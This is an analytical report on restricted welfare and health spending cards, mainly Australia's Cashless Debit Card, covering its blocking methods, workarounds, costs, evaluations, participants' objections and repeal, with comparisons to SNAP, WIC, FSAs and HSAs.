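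Congress expanded health savings accounts (HSAs) in its 2025 tax law. Since January 2026, people with bronze or catastrophic insurance plans have been able to pay into an HSA, and account holders can use the money to pay a primary care practice a monthly fee of up to $150 for one person, according to Blessing's *Bronze and catastrophic health plans bought outside the Marketplace count as HSA-eligible*.

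An FSA administrator can read a doubtful letter of medical necessity and refuse the claim, but an HSA holder can simply keep the letter, and perhaps nobody will ever check it. If the IRS audits the return and rejects the letter, the holder owes the tax and the penalty. On a $2,000 exercise bike, someone in the 22% bracket would owe $440 in tax and a $400 penalty. Kroma Wellness' *What is a Letter of Medical Necessity, and how is this compliant?*, a seller's help page, promises that Truemed will pay "the full amount you should have saved" after a rejection. Read literally, that covers the tax but not the penalty.

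## Australia's Cashless Debit Card: what it blocked and what it cost

Most people on Australia's Cashless Debit Card did not choose to be on it. The government put them on the card because they lived in one of a few selected regions and received certain welfare payments. It wanted to reduce harm from alcohol, gambling and illegal drugs. The card was introduced in 2016 in Ceduna, a remote part of South Australia, and in the East Kimberley in Western Australia. By early 2019 it had spread to the Goldfields, also in Western Australia, and to the area around Bundaberg and Hervey Bay in Queensland, where it applied to people aged 35 or under.

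The main source on the card's costs is *Cost-benefit analysis of the Cashless Debit* (2021), which the Centre for International Economics, a private consultancy, wrote for the Department of Social Services. The department later released it under freedom of information law. The study covers these four regions up to June 2020, when about 13,000 people there were using the card. All dollar amounts below are Australian.

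### How much of the money was restricted

The government usually paid 80% of a person's welfare payment into a restricted account linked to the card. The other 20% went into their ordinary bank account, and they could spend it on anything. They couldn't use the card to gamble, withdraw cash, or buy alcohol or some gift cards. In the Northern Territory, where people on an older welfare card could switch to this one from 2021, the restricted share was mostly 50%, according to the Australian National Audit Office's 2022 report *Implementation and Performance of the Cashless Debit Card Trial*.

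In the first four regions, people could also move up to $200 from the card to their ordinary account every 28 days without asking permission. This made a large difference to people on low payments. Excluding a temporary pandemic supplement, an unemployed person received around $550 a fortnight in mid-2020, or $1,100 over 28 days. Of this, $880 went onto the card and $220 was unrestricted. A $200 transfer raised the unrestricted amount to $420, or 38% of the total.

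Many people could therefore have kept drinking as before. The Centre for International Economics notes that households living mainly on benefits other than the age and veterans' pensions spend about 8% of their budget on alcohol and tobacco, well below the 20% that the card left unrestricted. This put a typical household in the same position as an inframarginal SNAP household. Some low-income households spend more than 20% of their income on alcohol, and the card was aimed at people like them.

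### From approved shops to blocked shops

Australia already had a restricted welfare card, the BasicsCard, dating from 2007. It worked only at shops that had signed a contract with the government, according to Minderoo Foundation's *Cashless Debit Card Technology Report* (2017). To qualify, a shop had to make most of its sales from goods such as food and clothing, and less than half from excluded goods, which for this card included tobacco and pornography. The welfare agency usually paid the person's bills first and loaded what was left onto the card. The foundation had reason to dwell on the older card's faults because it campaigned for the newer one, which its founder, the mining businessman Andrew Forrest, had proposed in a 2014 review for the government.

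But government-commissioned evaluations found many of the same faults. Over half of the cardholders surveyed in one version of the scheme said they had wanted to buy things with the BasicsCard but couldn't. In the Northern Territory, cardholders couldn't use it to pay an electricity bill at the power company's office. Approving shops didn't stop every forbidden sale, either. One shopkeeper said the shop had nearly lost its right to accept the card after a customer managed to buy cigarettes with it, and that staff now checked customers' cards by hand.

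The Cashless Debit Card reversed the default by working at any shop that took Visa debit or eftpos, the domestic card network, unless someone had blocked that shop. Most shops that accepted the card had no agreement with anyone about it. It also came with a bank account, so people could pay bills and make some transfers themselves. Choosing between approving shops and blocking them involves the same trade-off as choosing between WIC's list of permitted foods and SNAP's exclusions.

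### Codes, named shops and goods

Indue, the financial company the government hired to run the card, refused any payment to a seller whose merchant category code marked it as a supplier of alcohol or gambling. It could also block a particular shop by its identification number, which is useful when a bottle shop's category code doesn't show that it sells alcohol.

Neither method handles merchants that sell both allowed and prohibited goods. The Minderoo Foundation gives the example of a pub with a bistro, where the card can't be used to buy fish and chips because the pub has an alcohol seller's code. At a supermarket, by contrast, the code allows purchases of gift cards as well as food.

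In the trial towns, people filled these gaps. The pub got a separate payment terminal for meals, and supermarket staff learned to recognise the card and refuse it if the basket contained alcohol or a gift card. The foundation judged that this worked but was very expensive, and that a larger scheme would need item-level checks. It expected the big supermarket chains to manage these checks, and suggested that the government pay part of the cost. Smaller shops were harder because up to 500 companies, many of them based overseas, supplied tills in Australia. For those shops, the foundation proposed a message on the payment terminal prompting the cashier to check the goods.

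By 2021 more than 7,000 stores had item-level blocking. Other mixed merchants could sign an agreement not to sell restricted goods to cardholders, so their staff had to do the checking.

In 2017, the card still worked online only at a small group of approved sellers, much like the BasicsCard. The Minderoo Foundation thought it was impossible to check online purchases item by item, because shopping-cart software couldn't send a list of goods to the payment processor. It recommended allowing all Australian websites and blocking individual ones by code or identification number.

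### Payments that the card refused

Indue recorded a reason whenever it refused a payment. The Centre for International Economics used monthly totals of these refusals to see how often people tried to buy something forbidden. It counted refusals for reasons such as a blocked merchant code, but not for unrelated ones such as a wrong PIN or an empty account. It also left out refusals at shops that Indue had not yet approved, because the card at first worked only at approved shops, and some of those not yet approved sold nothing restricted.

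Judging by the scales of the consultants' charts, there were only a few refusals for every hundred successful payments, or roughly one or two a month for each person using the card. The numbers varied from month to month, but the share rose over time, most clearly in places such as Ceduna where the card had been in use longest.

The share of people with refused payments was about the same however long ago they had opened the account, although the consultants had expected people to stop trying once they knew what the card would refuse. One community worker told them that people kept testing the card at different shops to see whether a payment would go through. That is plausible, because a failed attempt carried no penalty, and an occasional success at a shop with the wrong code would make it worth trying again. The consultants also considered that some people might be trying to buy alcohol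 while drunk.

They took the pattern as a sign that cardholders may have kept drinking. This goes further than the data allow. A declined payment at a pub could have been for food. People who found work left the card, so those with the oldest accounts may differ from newcomers, and individuals could have learned to stop trying to make blocked purchases even if the average stayed flat. None of the recorded reasons refers to a product, so Indue's records probably also omit purchases stopped by a till that detected wine in a basket or by a cashier who refused the card.

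### Ways around the card

Gift cards are the best documented workaround. During the trial, cardholders could buy a Woolworths gift card at a supermarket and spend it at Dan Murphy's, a chain of bottle shops under the same owner. They could also buy preloaded cards that work almost anywhere. The Minderoo Foundation reports that both methods came to light during the trial. University of Adelaide researchers who conducted interviews in the Goldfields also found that gift cards were the most common loophole. Item-level checks can close this loophole because the till can identify a gift card like any other product.

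Other workarounds need a second person. A cardholder might buy a neighbour $50 of groceries and get $50 of beer in return. Both look like ordinary purchases to the shop and the bank. The Centre for International Economics gives such exchanges as one reason card data can't show whether spending on alcohol fell, but it doesn't estimate how common they were. Reselling goods bought with the card would be just as hard to detect. The Centre also raises the possibility that some people stole goods to sell for alcohol money, but only as something that might have offset any fall in crime from having less cash around.

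Some cardholders could get cash from relatives, and others took short-term, high-interest loans from payday lenders. Age and veterans' pensioners didn't have to join, so they still received cash, and family members could press them for it. Australians call this humbugging, and the Minderoo Foundation thought it especially common in Indigenous communities with close kinship ties. It recommended promoting a voluntary version of the card so that people could protect their money from such demands. There is some evidence that this can work. A community worker told the consultants that older cardholders had become safer from theft by their families, since a stolen card couldn't be turned into cash or alcohol.

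Swapping cards with someone else is harder to assess. The Minderoo Foundation says that cardholders "may" do this and, in the same passage, expects it to remain common, but gives no figures. It considered fingerprint checks like those India was introducing, but judged them impractical because Australia had no central fingerprint database and the equipment would cost too much. The foundation also suspected that some people overpaid bills through Centrepay, the government's bill-paying service, so that the refund would go to an unrestricted account. Its solution was to send refunds back to the card.

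A shopkeeper could also help a cardholder get around the block by ringing up alcohol as food. The cigarettes sold on a BasicsCard could have been disguised this way or sold by mistake. An item-level check makes this harder, but a willing cashier could still get around it, as with WIC.

Nobody has estimated how much restricted money people spent or converted to cash through all these routes combined. The department was poorly placed to do so because it had not effectively monitored how much unrestricted cash was available in the trial towns, according to a 2018 ANAO audit. Community workers told the consultants that people dependent on alcohol were the most likely to find a way around the card.

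### Ordinary things that need cash

The limit on cash also stopped purchases that nobody had meant to forbid, most clearly those of second-hand goods. Private sellers of used fridges or cars usually want cash, so people on the card found it harder to buy cheaply, and some had to pay shop prices. A 2020 study led by Greg Marston, which the Centre for International Economics summarises, collected several such cases.

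The card could block rent payments when the arrangement was informal, such as paying board to a relative or subletting a room. Cardholders could apply to have the payment allowed, but community workers described the process as complex and said the delays could damage relations with the landlord. People who paid rent by regular transfer seem to have had fewer problems.

Parents had the most need of small sums of cash, for school excursions and lunch money. In ORIMA Research's 2017 evaluation of the first two regions, 24% of participants with children said they were worse off because they couldn't buy things for their children with cash, while 17% said they were better off because they could meet basic needs more easily. In some remote communities, the card machines went down for days at a time, and shops wrote IOUs for customers who had no cash, at the risk of never being paid. People travelling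 outside the card's regions reported that some businesses, including places to stay, wouldn't take it.

The Minderoo Foundation wanted market stalls and tradespeople to buy small card readers, which cost $20 to $50 but can carry high transaction fees. The readers would help people buy from a coffee cart but would do little for someone buying a neighbour's sofa.

The Centre for International Economics estimated that the loss of cash cost about $571,000 in 2019/20, or roughly a dollar a week per cardholder. It estimated how many card payments people would otherwise have made in cash, and multiplied that number by the difference in processing costs, since cash is slightly cheaper to process for small amounts. This method measures the wrong thing because it leaves out what people lose when they can't buy something with cash. If someone can't buy a $100 second-hand fridge and pays $600 for a new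 one, the loss is about $500, but the calculation counts a few cents at most. The consultants acknowledged that their figure was too low.

### What the card cost

By June 2020 the government had spent $79.8 million on the card in the four regions. Of that, $39.0 million went to Indue, the company that built the software, ran the accounts and paid local organisations to help people with problems such as lost cards. Australia's major banks hadn't wanted to run the trial. The rest of the money went mostly on the department's own staff and systems, with smaller amounts for evaluations, publicity and legal advice.

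To compare costs with benefits, the consultants converted both into 2020 prices and discounted them at 7% a year back to 2015/16, so later sums count for less.

| Item, 2015/16 to 2019/20 | Discounted value |
|---|---|
| Government spending on the card | $67.4 million |
| Inconvenience of having less cash | about $0.9 million |
| **Total costs** | **$68.3 million** |
| Less harm from alcohol | $8.5 million |
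| Less harm from gambling | $2.3 million |
| Children's wellbeing, net | about $0.1 million |
| **Total benefits** | **$10.9 million** |

The benefits were 16% of the costs, with a benefit of $540 and a cost of $3,379 per participant. The consultants divided the totals by the sum of each year's participant numbers, so someone who spent three years on the card counts about three times. The $3,379 is therefore closer to the cost of keeping one person on the card for one year.

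The government spent roughly 30 cents to restrict each dollar on the card, based on a person who received $550 a fortnight and had about $11,400 a year on it. Retailers forecast that the American soda and candy limits would cost under 1% of SNAP benefits, although SNAP can spread its costs over tens of millions of people and already had a card system. In 2019/20 the Australian card cost $6.64 per payment, compared with about $0.80 for an ordinary debit card payment in a 2005 study that the consultants cite.

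The cost per person fell as the scheme grew. The 12-month trial cost $18.3 million, according to ANAO, including $8.9 million for Indue. That is about $8,700 for each of the roughly 2,100 participants in March 2017, though much of the money went on setting up the system. The whole programme cost $36.5 million in 2020–21, and ANAO counted 16,685 active participants in February 2022, so the cost per person had probably fallen to somewhat over $2,000.

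One purpose of the trial was to find a cheaper replacement for the BasicsCard, and it is unclear whether the government succeeded. In 2011–12, income management in the Northern Territory cost $6,600 to $7,900 per person in remote areas, but $2,400 to $2,800 in towns. About half of Cashless Debit Card users in June 2020 lived around Bundaberg and Hervey Bay, which are much easier to serve than remote communities, so a lower average cost doesn't prove that the card itself was cheaper to run.

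### How the consultants valued the benefits

Most of the estimated benefit comes from less alcohol misuse. The Centre for International Economics started from a study that put the cost of alcohol misuse in Australia at $14.4 billion in 2010, counting lost work, road accidents, crime and health care. Updated to 2020, the figure was $21.3 billion, or $1,062 per adult.

It then adjusted that figure for each region, using a standard questionnaire that scores how risky a person's drinking is. In the East Kimberley, 17.6% of participants had high or very high scores, about three times the national share of 5.95%, so the consultants tripled the cost to $3,141 per person. These participants were already on the card when they answered, so the $3,141 is the cost that remained after any improvement.

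The consultants estimated the size of the improvement from a University of Adelaide survey that asked participants whether the card had changed their drinking. They assumed that a risky drinker causes 2.7 times as much harm as a light drinker, and treated everyone who reported cutting down as having gone from risky to light drinking, which removes 63% of the harm. If 30% of risky drinkers said they had cut down, harm would fall by 19%. The estimated reduction was 15% to 20% across the four regions. If it was 20% in the East Kimberley, the cost there would have been about $3,930 without the card, and the card saved roughly $790 per person each year.

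Almost every step is open to doubt. People may overstate or understate their drinking. Community workers said that neighbours disapproved of anyone who supported the card, so some who had benefited wouldn't admit it. The figure of 2.7 comes from a single study of 330 patients in Sydney, published in 1995. Nobody surveyed Bundaberg and Hervey Bay, so the consultants gave that region the average improvement of the other three.

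Community workers thought that light and moderate drinkers had cut down the most, but the calculation counts a benefit only for people who drank at risky levels. The survey supports the calculation on this point, because the riskiest drinkers made up 10% of participants but 15% of those who said they were drinking less at a time.

The University of Adelaide's researchers also warned that they couldn't attribute the change to the card alone, because the government had paid for extra drug and alcohol counselling in the same places. The cost-benefit analysis leaves out the $6.8 million that the department spent on such services but counts any resulting fall in drinking as a benefit of the card, which inflates the card's net benefit.

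The smaller gambling estimate combines survey answers with research on what gambling costs society. The survey asked how often people gambled, not how much they lost.

The consultants tested how far their conclusion depended on these assumptions. About 42% of the alcohol benefit comes from avoiding lost work, which is doubtful for people who mostly had no job. Without it, the ratio of benefits to costs falls to 0.11. If risky drinkers cause 5.9 times as much harm as light drinkers, the alcohol benefit rises to $12.0 million and the ratio to about 0.21. The original estimate of total benefits would have had to be more than six times as large to match the costs, and no test brought it close. Indue's fees alone were about three times the total benefit.

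The consultants left some effects out of the calculation because they couldn't measure them or tie them to the card. The omitted harms include participants' distress, their loss of control over their money, and the effect on small businesses. The omitted benefits include any gains in jobs, safety and housing, where the evidence was mixed or showed no change.

The 2018 audit criticised the department for not carrying out the cost-benefit analysis it had planned for the trial. In December 2020 Parliament voted to continue the card, and in March 2021 it was extended to Cape York and the Northern Territory. The consultants didn't deliver their analysis until September 2021, and ANAO found that the department had not used it.

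## Australia's Cashless Debit Card: its effects, participants' objections and its abolition

The benefits in the cost-benefit analysis came mostly from cardholders' own reports that they were drinking less. ORIMA Research collected such reports in 2016 and 2017, and the University of Adelaide collected them mostly in 2019. Many people told each team that they had cut down, but neither team could determine what those people would have done without the card.

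### The 2017 evaluation

ORIMA's interviewers stopped people at busy spots in Ceduna and the East Kimberley, speaking to 552 cardholders in August and September 2016 and 479 in May and June 2017. According to the Department of Social Services' *Cashless Debit Card Trial Evaluation* (2017), 25% of those who drank before the trial said in 2016 that they drank less often, and 41% said so in 2017. The share who said they gambled less often rose from 32% to 48%, and the share who said they used illegal drugs less often rose from 24% to 48%, though only 62 people answered the drugs question in 2017.

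In 2017, people had to compare their drinking with what they remembered from more than a year earlier, and some may have given the interviewer answers they thought were acceptable. Only 134 cardholders took part in both rounds, so part of the rise could come from interviewing different people.

ORIMA also looked at official records, which don't depend on people's memories. Poker machine takings in and around Ceduna were 12% lower in the card's first year than in the year before, and alcohol-related hospital visits there fell. Crime statistics showed no improvement, except for drug-driving offences and arrests for public drunkenness in Ceduna. The poker machine figure is probably the best evidence for the card, but it covers only one year in one small area.

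The extra counselling that came with the card and the existing limits on takeaway alcohol in both regions might also help explain the change. ORIMA argued that the limits couldn't explain it because they dated from 2011 and 2012, so people had already adjusted to them. But the East Kimberley tightened enforcement in December 2015, four months before the card began, which weakens the argument there. ORIMA also compared cardholders who had used support services with those who hadn't, and concluded that the card had an effect of its own. But everyone in that comparison had the card, so it can't show what would have happened without it.

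ORIMA nevertheless concluded that the card had reduced drinking and gambling. But in its 2018 audit, ANAO called the department's monitoring and evaluation inadequate and found it difficult to conclude whether harm had fallen. The department had not arranged adequate measurements before the card started, and ORIMA had not used all the official data that the evaluation plan called for.

### The 2021 evaluation

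The department hired the University of Adelaide in November 2018 to study Ceduna, the East Kimberley and the Goldfields. The researchers contacted 4,424 cardholders and got 1,963 usable survey responses. They also interviewed 231 cardholders and 178 stakeholders, mostly people from local organisations. The University of Adelaide (2021) reported these results:

| Outcome | Change since the card began | Did the card cause it? |
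|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | people drank less | not possible to credit the card alone |
| Gambling | short-term fall | the card seems to have helped |
| Illegal drugs | mixed evidence | no conclusion |
| Safety | better, except in the Goldfields | not possible to credit the card alone |
| Children's welfare | little agreement; most cardholders saw no major change | no conclusion |
| Employment | no discernible change | – |

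In the evaluation, gambling became 3.5% less common, but the Australian National Audit Office noted in 2022 that the same method gave a net 5% increase in illegal drug use. Either the card may have reduced gambling while drug use grew, or the method is unreliable and the gambling result is doubtful too.

The Centre for International Economics modelled how long people stayed unemployed and found that cardholders did no better than people in surrounding areas. It also found signs that some kinds of crime had become more common, including domestic violence in the Goldfields and stealing in the East Kimberley.

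The University of Adelaide could not fill the gaps that ANAO had criticised in 2018. The department asked for a single round of surveys and decided against a comparison group, citing time and money. The "baseline" interviews in the Goldfields took place three to six months after the card arrived. The researchers considered ORIMA's methods flawed, so they didn't use its 2016 results as a baseline either. They looked at regional data on crime and other matters, but judged it of limited value for measuring the card's effect. ANAO pointed out that they had not used data on alcohol sales, emergency hospital visits or wastewater tests, which they could have used to check what people said about their drinking.

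### The review that the law required

In September 2018, Parliament passed an amendment requiring an independent expert to review any evaluation of the card within six months. The expert had to consult cardholders, assess whether the policy worked and recommend whether to extend it beyond the trial regions.

No such expert examined the University of Adelaide's work. The department's executives approved a review in February 2021, but the department later decided that it didn't have to hold one, because it had commissioned the evaluation in November 2018 and the requirement took effect in December. In 2022, ANAO said that the lack of a review was contrary to the law and recommended an external one. The department refused, saying that a review would only restate known problems with the data and waste money.

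The evaluation also came too late to inform Parliament's main decision. The National Indigenous Times' *Long-awaited Cashless Debit Card evaluation made public* (2021) reports that the government received it on 27 October 2020, after introducing legislation to make the card permanent in the trial regions. The evaluation became public only in February 2021, two months after Parliament voted to continue the card.

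The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) concluded in 2022 that the department had run the scheme largely effectively but had not shown that it was meeting its objectives. The department had used the evaluation to report that it had met its own target for reducing social harm. Another target was for 95% of participants to activate their cards and buy unrestricted goods with them, which most people on a compulsory card would do whether or not the card helped them.

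### Stronger evidence from the Northern Territory

Researchers have measured the effects of Australian income management more convincingly in the Northern Territory, where an earlier version set aside half of everyone's welfare payments in selected Aboriginal communities for essentials such as food and rent. The government introduced it in stages to 73 communities and town camps between September 2007 and October 2008.

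*The Effect of Quarantining Welfare on School Attendance in Indigenous Communities* (Cobb-Clark, Kettlewell and colleagues, 2021) used daily school records to compare communities where quarantining had started with those still waiting, much as Meckel compared Texas counties during the switch to WIC cards. This method works only if officials didn't choose start dates based on existing attendance trends. A community could start once it had a licensed shop, welfare staff and police, and none of the conditions concerned schools. Community characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in start dates.

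School attendance fell by 3 percentage points, or 4.7%, on average over the first five months. That is about one more absent child a day in a class of 30. Attendance then returned to its earlier level but did not rise above it, although the government had hoped that parents would spend more on their children. The drop was larger among secondary pupils and among pupils who had been more likely to attend.

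Doyle, Schurer and Silburn used the same staggered dates in *Unintended consequences of welfare reform* to study babies whose mothers were pregnant when the scheme arrived. These babies weighed 85 grams less on average, and their risk of low birth weight rose by 3 percentage points. Their mothers did not smoke or drink more during pregnancy, according to the University of Sydney (2017).

Both studies point to money problems during the introduction. At first there was no card, and people could spend the restricted half at a licensed community shop, through gift cards from the welfare agency or by having the agency pay their bills. Stefanie Schurer, who worked on both studies, also told SBS that relatives made more demands on mothers for money. One of the scheme's informal aims had been to protect women from such demands.

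These results apply only partly to the Cashless Debit Card, which worked at far more shops. In an earlier version of the study, Cobb-Clark, Kettlewell and colleagues (2018) found that the drop in attendance almost disappeared once administration became more flexible. This suggests that much of the harm came from the difficulty of using the money, which a better card would reduce.

However, the later card restricted 80% of payments instead of 50%, and most people were put on it without their consent. Nearly half of the cardholders ORIMA interviewed in 2016 had trouble using it, compared with a third in 2017. A milder version of the same disruption therefore seems plausible. Sven Silburn, who worked on both Northern Territory studies, warned in the SBS report that even amended income management might have similar effects.

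### What cardholders objected to

Shame was a common complaint, though the two evaluations differ widely on how common. In ORIMA's 2017 survey, only 4% of cardholders raised stigma or shame. In the University of Adelaide's survey, a majority reported feelings of discrimination, embarrassment or unfairness. ORIMA counted people who brought up the subject themselves, whereas the University of Adelaide also asked about it directly. Many people who feel embarrassed at a till may not mention it when asked what is wrong with their card, so ORIMA's figure probably understates the problem.

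Others objected to being on the card at all. People were put on it because of where they lived and which payment they received, and nobody first checked whether each person drank heavily or gambled. According to the University of Adelaide's survey, only 10% to 20% of cardholders drank at levels that could count as a problem, about 6% used illegal drugs and around 15% had gambled before the card. Even allowing for people who hid these habits, the card restricted many people who had none of the problems it was meant to address. Stakeholders told ORIMA that some people who spent their money responsibly felt "penalised".

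Australia had an alternative in Cape York, where the Family Responsibilities Commission, an independent public body, decided how much of the payment to restrict for each person referred to it. This takes longer, but it ties the restriction to an individual case. A rule for a whole town reaches people who would deny having a problem, but it also restricts their neighbours.

The card disproportionately affected Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. According to a 2018 audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), they made up 77% of cardholders in Ceduna and 81% in the East Kimberley in March 2017. The same audit put them at around 30% of the population of the two regions and less than 3% of Australia's. The rule did not mention race, but the government chose remote places where many Indigenous people relied on welfare, and it exempted wages and the age pension.

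In the University of Adelaide's interviews, cardholders and stakeholders also reported a large decline in cardholders' independence. In the survey, however, about half reported more control over their lives and half less. Those reporting more control were largely Indigenous, while a large majority of non-Indigenous cardholders in the Goldfields said they had less control over their lives and money.

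Leaving the card was difficult. Someone who wanted to exit had to meet set criteria and supply documents to prove it, and ANAO counted only 591 exits by February 2022. Local panels in the first two regions could lower the restricted share from 80% to 50%, but they were slow to start and cardholders heard little about them. People could also apply for an exemption if the card posed a serious risk to their mental, physical or emotional wellbeing. The Department of Social Services (2021) published these totals up to August of that year:

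| Region | Applications | Approved | Not approved | Indigenous share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceduna | 45 | 33 | 12 | 18% |
| East Kimberley | 53 | 35 | 18 | 57% |
| Goldfields | 180 | 119 | 61 | 18% |
| Bundaberg and Hervey Bay | 75 | 35 | 40 | 20% |

The department approved 63% of the applications for exemption, but it received only 353 from regions with thousands of cardholders. In Ceduna, about 12 of the 45 applicants were Indigenous, a far lower share than among cardholders there. Indigenous cardholders may have been less keen to leave, as some of the survey answers suggest, or they may have found it harder to apply, and the totals fit either explanation.

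### People who wanted the card

Some of the card's strongest supporters were Indigenous leaders in the places that got it. Community leaders in Ceduna signed an agreement with the government in August 2015, before Parliament passed the law allowing the trial. ANAO reported in 2018 that the department had consulted extensively in both regions. University of Adelaide researchers nevertheless heard complaints about the consultation.

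Leaders and service workers told ORIMA that more families were having picnics and using the parks, and returning tourists said they felt safer. Police said they had more time for prevention because they had fewer incidents to deal with. Leaders, service workers and shopkeepers rated the severity of violence and crime on a scale of 0 to 10. Their rating fell from 7.0 before the trial to 5.0 in 2017 in Ceduna, and from 8.0 to 6.4 in the East Kimberley. Many wanted the government to extend the card across the country.

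These are the impressions of fewer than a hundred people, and the crime statistics mostly don't match them. But police figures leave out much of what residents notice, such as whether children can play in a park without drunk adults nearby. Leaders also had to deal with what heavy drinking did to whole families, which a survey of cardholders captures poorly.

Some cardholders agreed with them. In ORIMA's 2017 survey, 23% said the card had made their lives better and 32% said it had made them worse, compared with 22% and 49% the year before. Indigenous cardholders were more likely than others to say the card had improved their lives (26% against 15%). In the same survey, 45% of all cardholders said they had been able to save more money than before, and 40% of those caring for children said they could now care for them better.

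The University of Adelaide found that the people the card seemed to help most with money were probably the most vulnerable, and may have included some whose relatives had been taking their cash. Most stakeholders wanted the card to continue in some form, but most surveyed cardholders would have preferred to come off it. These views are compatible, because a service worker could see a calmer town while a cardholder who didn't drink got only the inconvenience.

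Before the card, both regions had an older form of income management, and most people on it had volunteered, so some welfare recipients there clearly wanted help setting money aside. The Cashless Debit Card was also open to volunteers, including wage earners and pensioners, but only six people had volunteered by May 2017.

### Repeal, and what replaced the card

The Labor Party promised in May 2021 to abolish the card if it won the next election, and it won a year later. On 3 June 2022, the new social services minister, Amanda Rishworth, said work on ending it had begun. She cited ANAO's new audit and said the previous government had spent more than $170 million on the card, according to SBS's *Cashless debit card to be abolished in Australia after scathing report*.

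A Senate committee examining the repeal bill received 83 submissions. Some witnesses said the card had harmed people and had never been shown to work, while others described its benefits in their communities and worried about what would happen once it ended. Parliament passed the bill on 28 September 2022, and the scheme took no new participants from 1 October.

The government amended the bill to create a replacement, Enhanced Income Management, which uses the same technology as the card and began on 6 March 2023. Cardholders in the Northern Territory, Cape York and the Queensland community of Doomadgee had to move to it. Those in Ceduna, the East Kimberley, the Goldfields, Bundaberg and Hervey Bay came off the card and could choose to join the new scheme.

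Very few people chose to stay on income management when the Cashless Debit Card was abolished. In its 2024 audit of the transition, the Australian National Audit Office counted 16,616 people on the card at the end of September 2022 and 4,039 who had transferred to income management by 10 March 2023. Of those who transferred, 181 had volunteered, or 4.5% by the audit's figures. Excluding the 3,858 who had to move leaves roughly 12,800 people who could choose, and about 1.4% of them chose to stay on income management.

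That is far below the 23% who told ORIMA that the card had improved their lives. People had to sign up for the new scheme, and many who would have stayed on a card by default may not have bothered. Some supporters probably also valued the card because it applied to everyone, since restricting only their own money would do little to reduce drinking in town. Still, such a low number suggests few people wanted the restriction for themselves.

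ANAO found that the government had handled the transition largely effectively, but it repeated its earlier criticism. It saw no evidence that the department had used previous audits or evaluations to design the new scheme, and the department had no plan to evaluate the scheme. Services Australia's monthly reports on product blocking left out some of the shops that used the blocking. The department agreed to check whether the blocking worked and to write an evaluation plan.

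Compulsory income management continued after the card was abolished. In early 2024, nearly 11,000 people were on the new scheme, only 4% of them volunteers, and another 19,559 were on the older BasicsCard scheme, which had stopped taking new participants in September 2023. The combined total was higher than the 25,000 or so people on income management at the end of 2017. Welfare recipients in Ceduna could by then choose whether to have their money restricted, but many in the Northern Territory could not. These numbers and rules may have changed by 2026.

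## What the cases have in common and where they differ

SNAP and health cards each have two sets of rules, so the comparison has six rows. SNAP has long paid only for food, and twelve states now also exclude some sweet products. FSAs and HSAs share a definition of medical spending but enforce it differently. Amounts in the last row are in Australian dollars.

| Programme | Where the check happens | Best measure of diversion | Cost and who bears it | Chief objection | Quality of the evidence |
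|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP, food only | store approval, till, card records | 1.6% of benefits, counting only stores' trades for cash | USDA, for monitoring and investigators | states refused to hand over recipients' data | eight estimates, resting on old guesses about dishonest stores |
| SNAP, soda and candy limits | till | not measured | stores: forecast of $1.6 billion to start, $759 million a year | embarrassment and confusion at the till | good on purchases, but only for the first six months |
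| WIC | till, against a state list | not measured | mostly government, for the switch to cards | finding the right product, and embarrassment over the wrong one | good on stores, conflicting on participation |
| FSA cards | seller's code, till, receipts | no estimate from the IRS | stores, for software and tills | declined cards and demands for receipts | rulings and individual complaints |
| HSA cards | tax return | 12% of money went to non-medical sellers, at one card company in 2008 | holders, who keep the receipts | critics say nobody checks | poor |
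| Cashless Debit Card | seller's code, and the till in some stores | not measured | government: $79.8 million by June 2020 | compulsion and shame | two evaluations without a comparison group |

Embarrassment or shame appears in three of the rows, and in all three programmes a card can fail in front of other shoppers. Texas Standard quotes a SNAP recipient named Allen, who hadn't expected the Texas limits to cover apple juice: "It's embarrassing enough to have to pull out a SNAP card". FSA holders complain about paperwork instead, perhaps because a health card doesn't mark anyone as poor.

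The best evidence comes from programmes that started at different times in different places. Texas introduced WIC cards county by county, and ten states limited soda between January and April 2026, so researchers could compare places that had made the change with places that hadn't yet. Australia's card also reached its regions in different years, but the department took no proper measurements beforehand and decided against a comparison group. The University of Adelaide's evaluation didn't make up for this, even though it cost A$2.5 million, according to ANAO, instead of the planned A$1.5 million.

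### What finer rules cost, and who pays

The soda and candy limits fit the idea that a finer rule costs more and that sellers pay for it. Tills already separated food from other goods, but to separate soda from juice, stores also need new price files, staff training and someone to read ingredient lists. In the retailers' forecast, grocers would pay $305 million at the start and then just over $281 million a year, according to Grocery Dive. Peter Matz of FMI, a food industry group, warned in *Study Cautions SNAP Purchase Restrictions Could Cost Retailers $1.6 Billion to Implement* (2025) that differing state rules would be especially hard on smaller and rural stores.

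With health cards too, more detailed limits cost stores more. Blocking a merchant code costs a pharmacy nothing, but the item check that the IRS approved in 2006 often required new software or a new cash register. WIC fits this pattern only partly. It has the most detailed list, but USDA and the states paid for much of the equipment, so a government can choose to cover the cost instead of leaving it to stores.

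Australia's card was expensive even though it banned only a short list of things. Most of the money went on running a separate payment system that only about 13,000 people were using in June 2020. The Centre for International Economics counted only government spending and cardholders' inconvenience, so the cost to shops is unknown.

How hard a spending restriction is to enforce seems to depend more on how purchases are checked than on how complicated the rule is. FSAs and HSAs both use the tax code's definition of a medical expense, which is at least as intricate as Oklahoma's definition of candy. Enforcing it takes much more work for FSAs, where the employer needs proof of every purchase, than for HSAs, where the bank needs none.

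### Cost per restricted dollar

If a cardholder in Australia received A$550 a fortnight all year and 80% of it went onto the card, the restricted money would total A$11,440 (A$440 × 26). The consultants' cost per participant was A$3,379, or about 30 cents per restricted dollar.

For the American limits, the retailers' forecast of $759 million a year, divided by the $95.8 billion that SNAP paid out in fiscal year 2025, gives 0.8 cents per dollar. Other reasonable assumptions change both figures:

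| Calculation | Cost per restricted dollar |
|---|---|
| Cashless Debit Card, to June 2020 | 30 cents |
| The same, if everyone moved the permitted A$200 off the card every 28 days | 38 cents |
| Cashless Debit Card, 2020–21 spending and February 2022 participants | 19 cents |
| SNAP limits, yearly cost only | 0.8 cents |
| The same, plus the starting cost spread over five years | 1.1 cents |
| SNAP limits, yearly cost, if the forecast covers only the 23 states that had won approval | 1.9 cents |

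The last row assumes those states pay out 41% of SNAP benefits, because they had 41% of authorised stores in the June 2025 counts that Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas used. Even the closest Australian and American figures in the table differ by a factor of ten.

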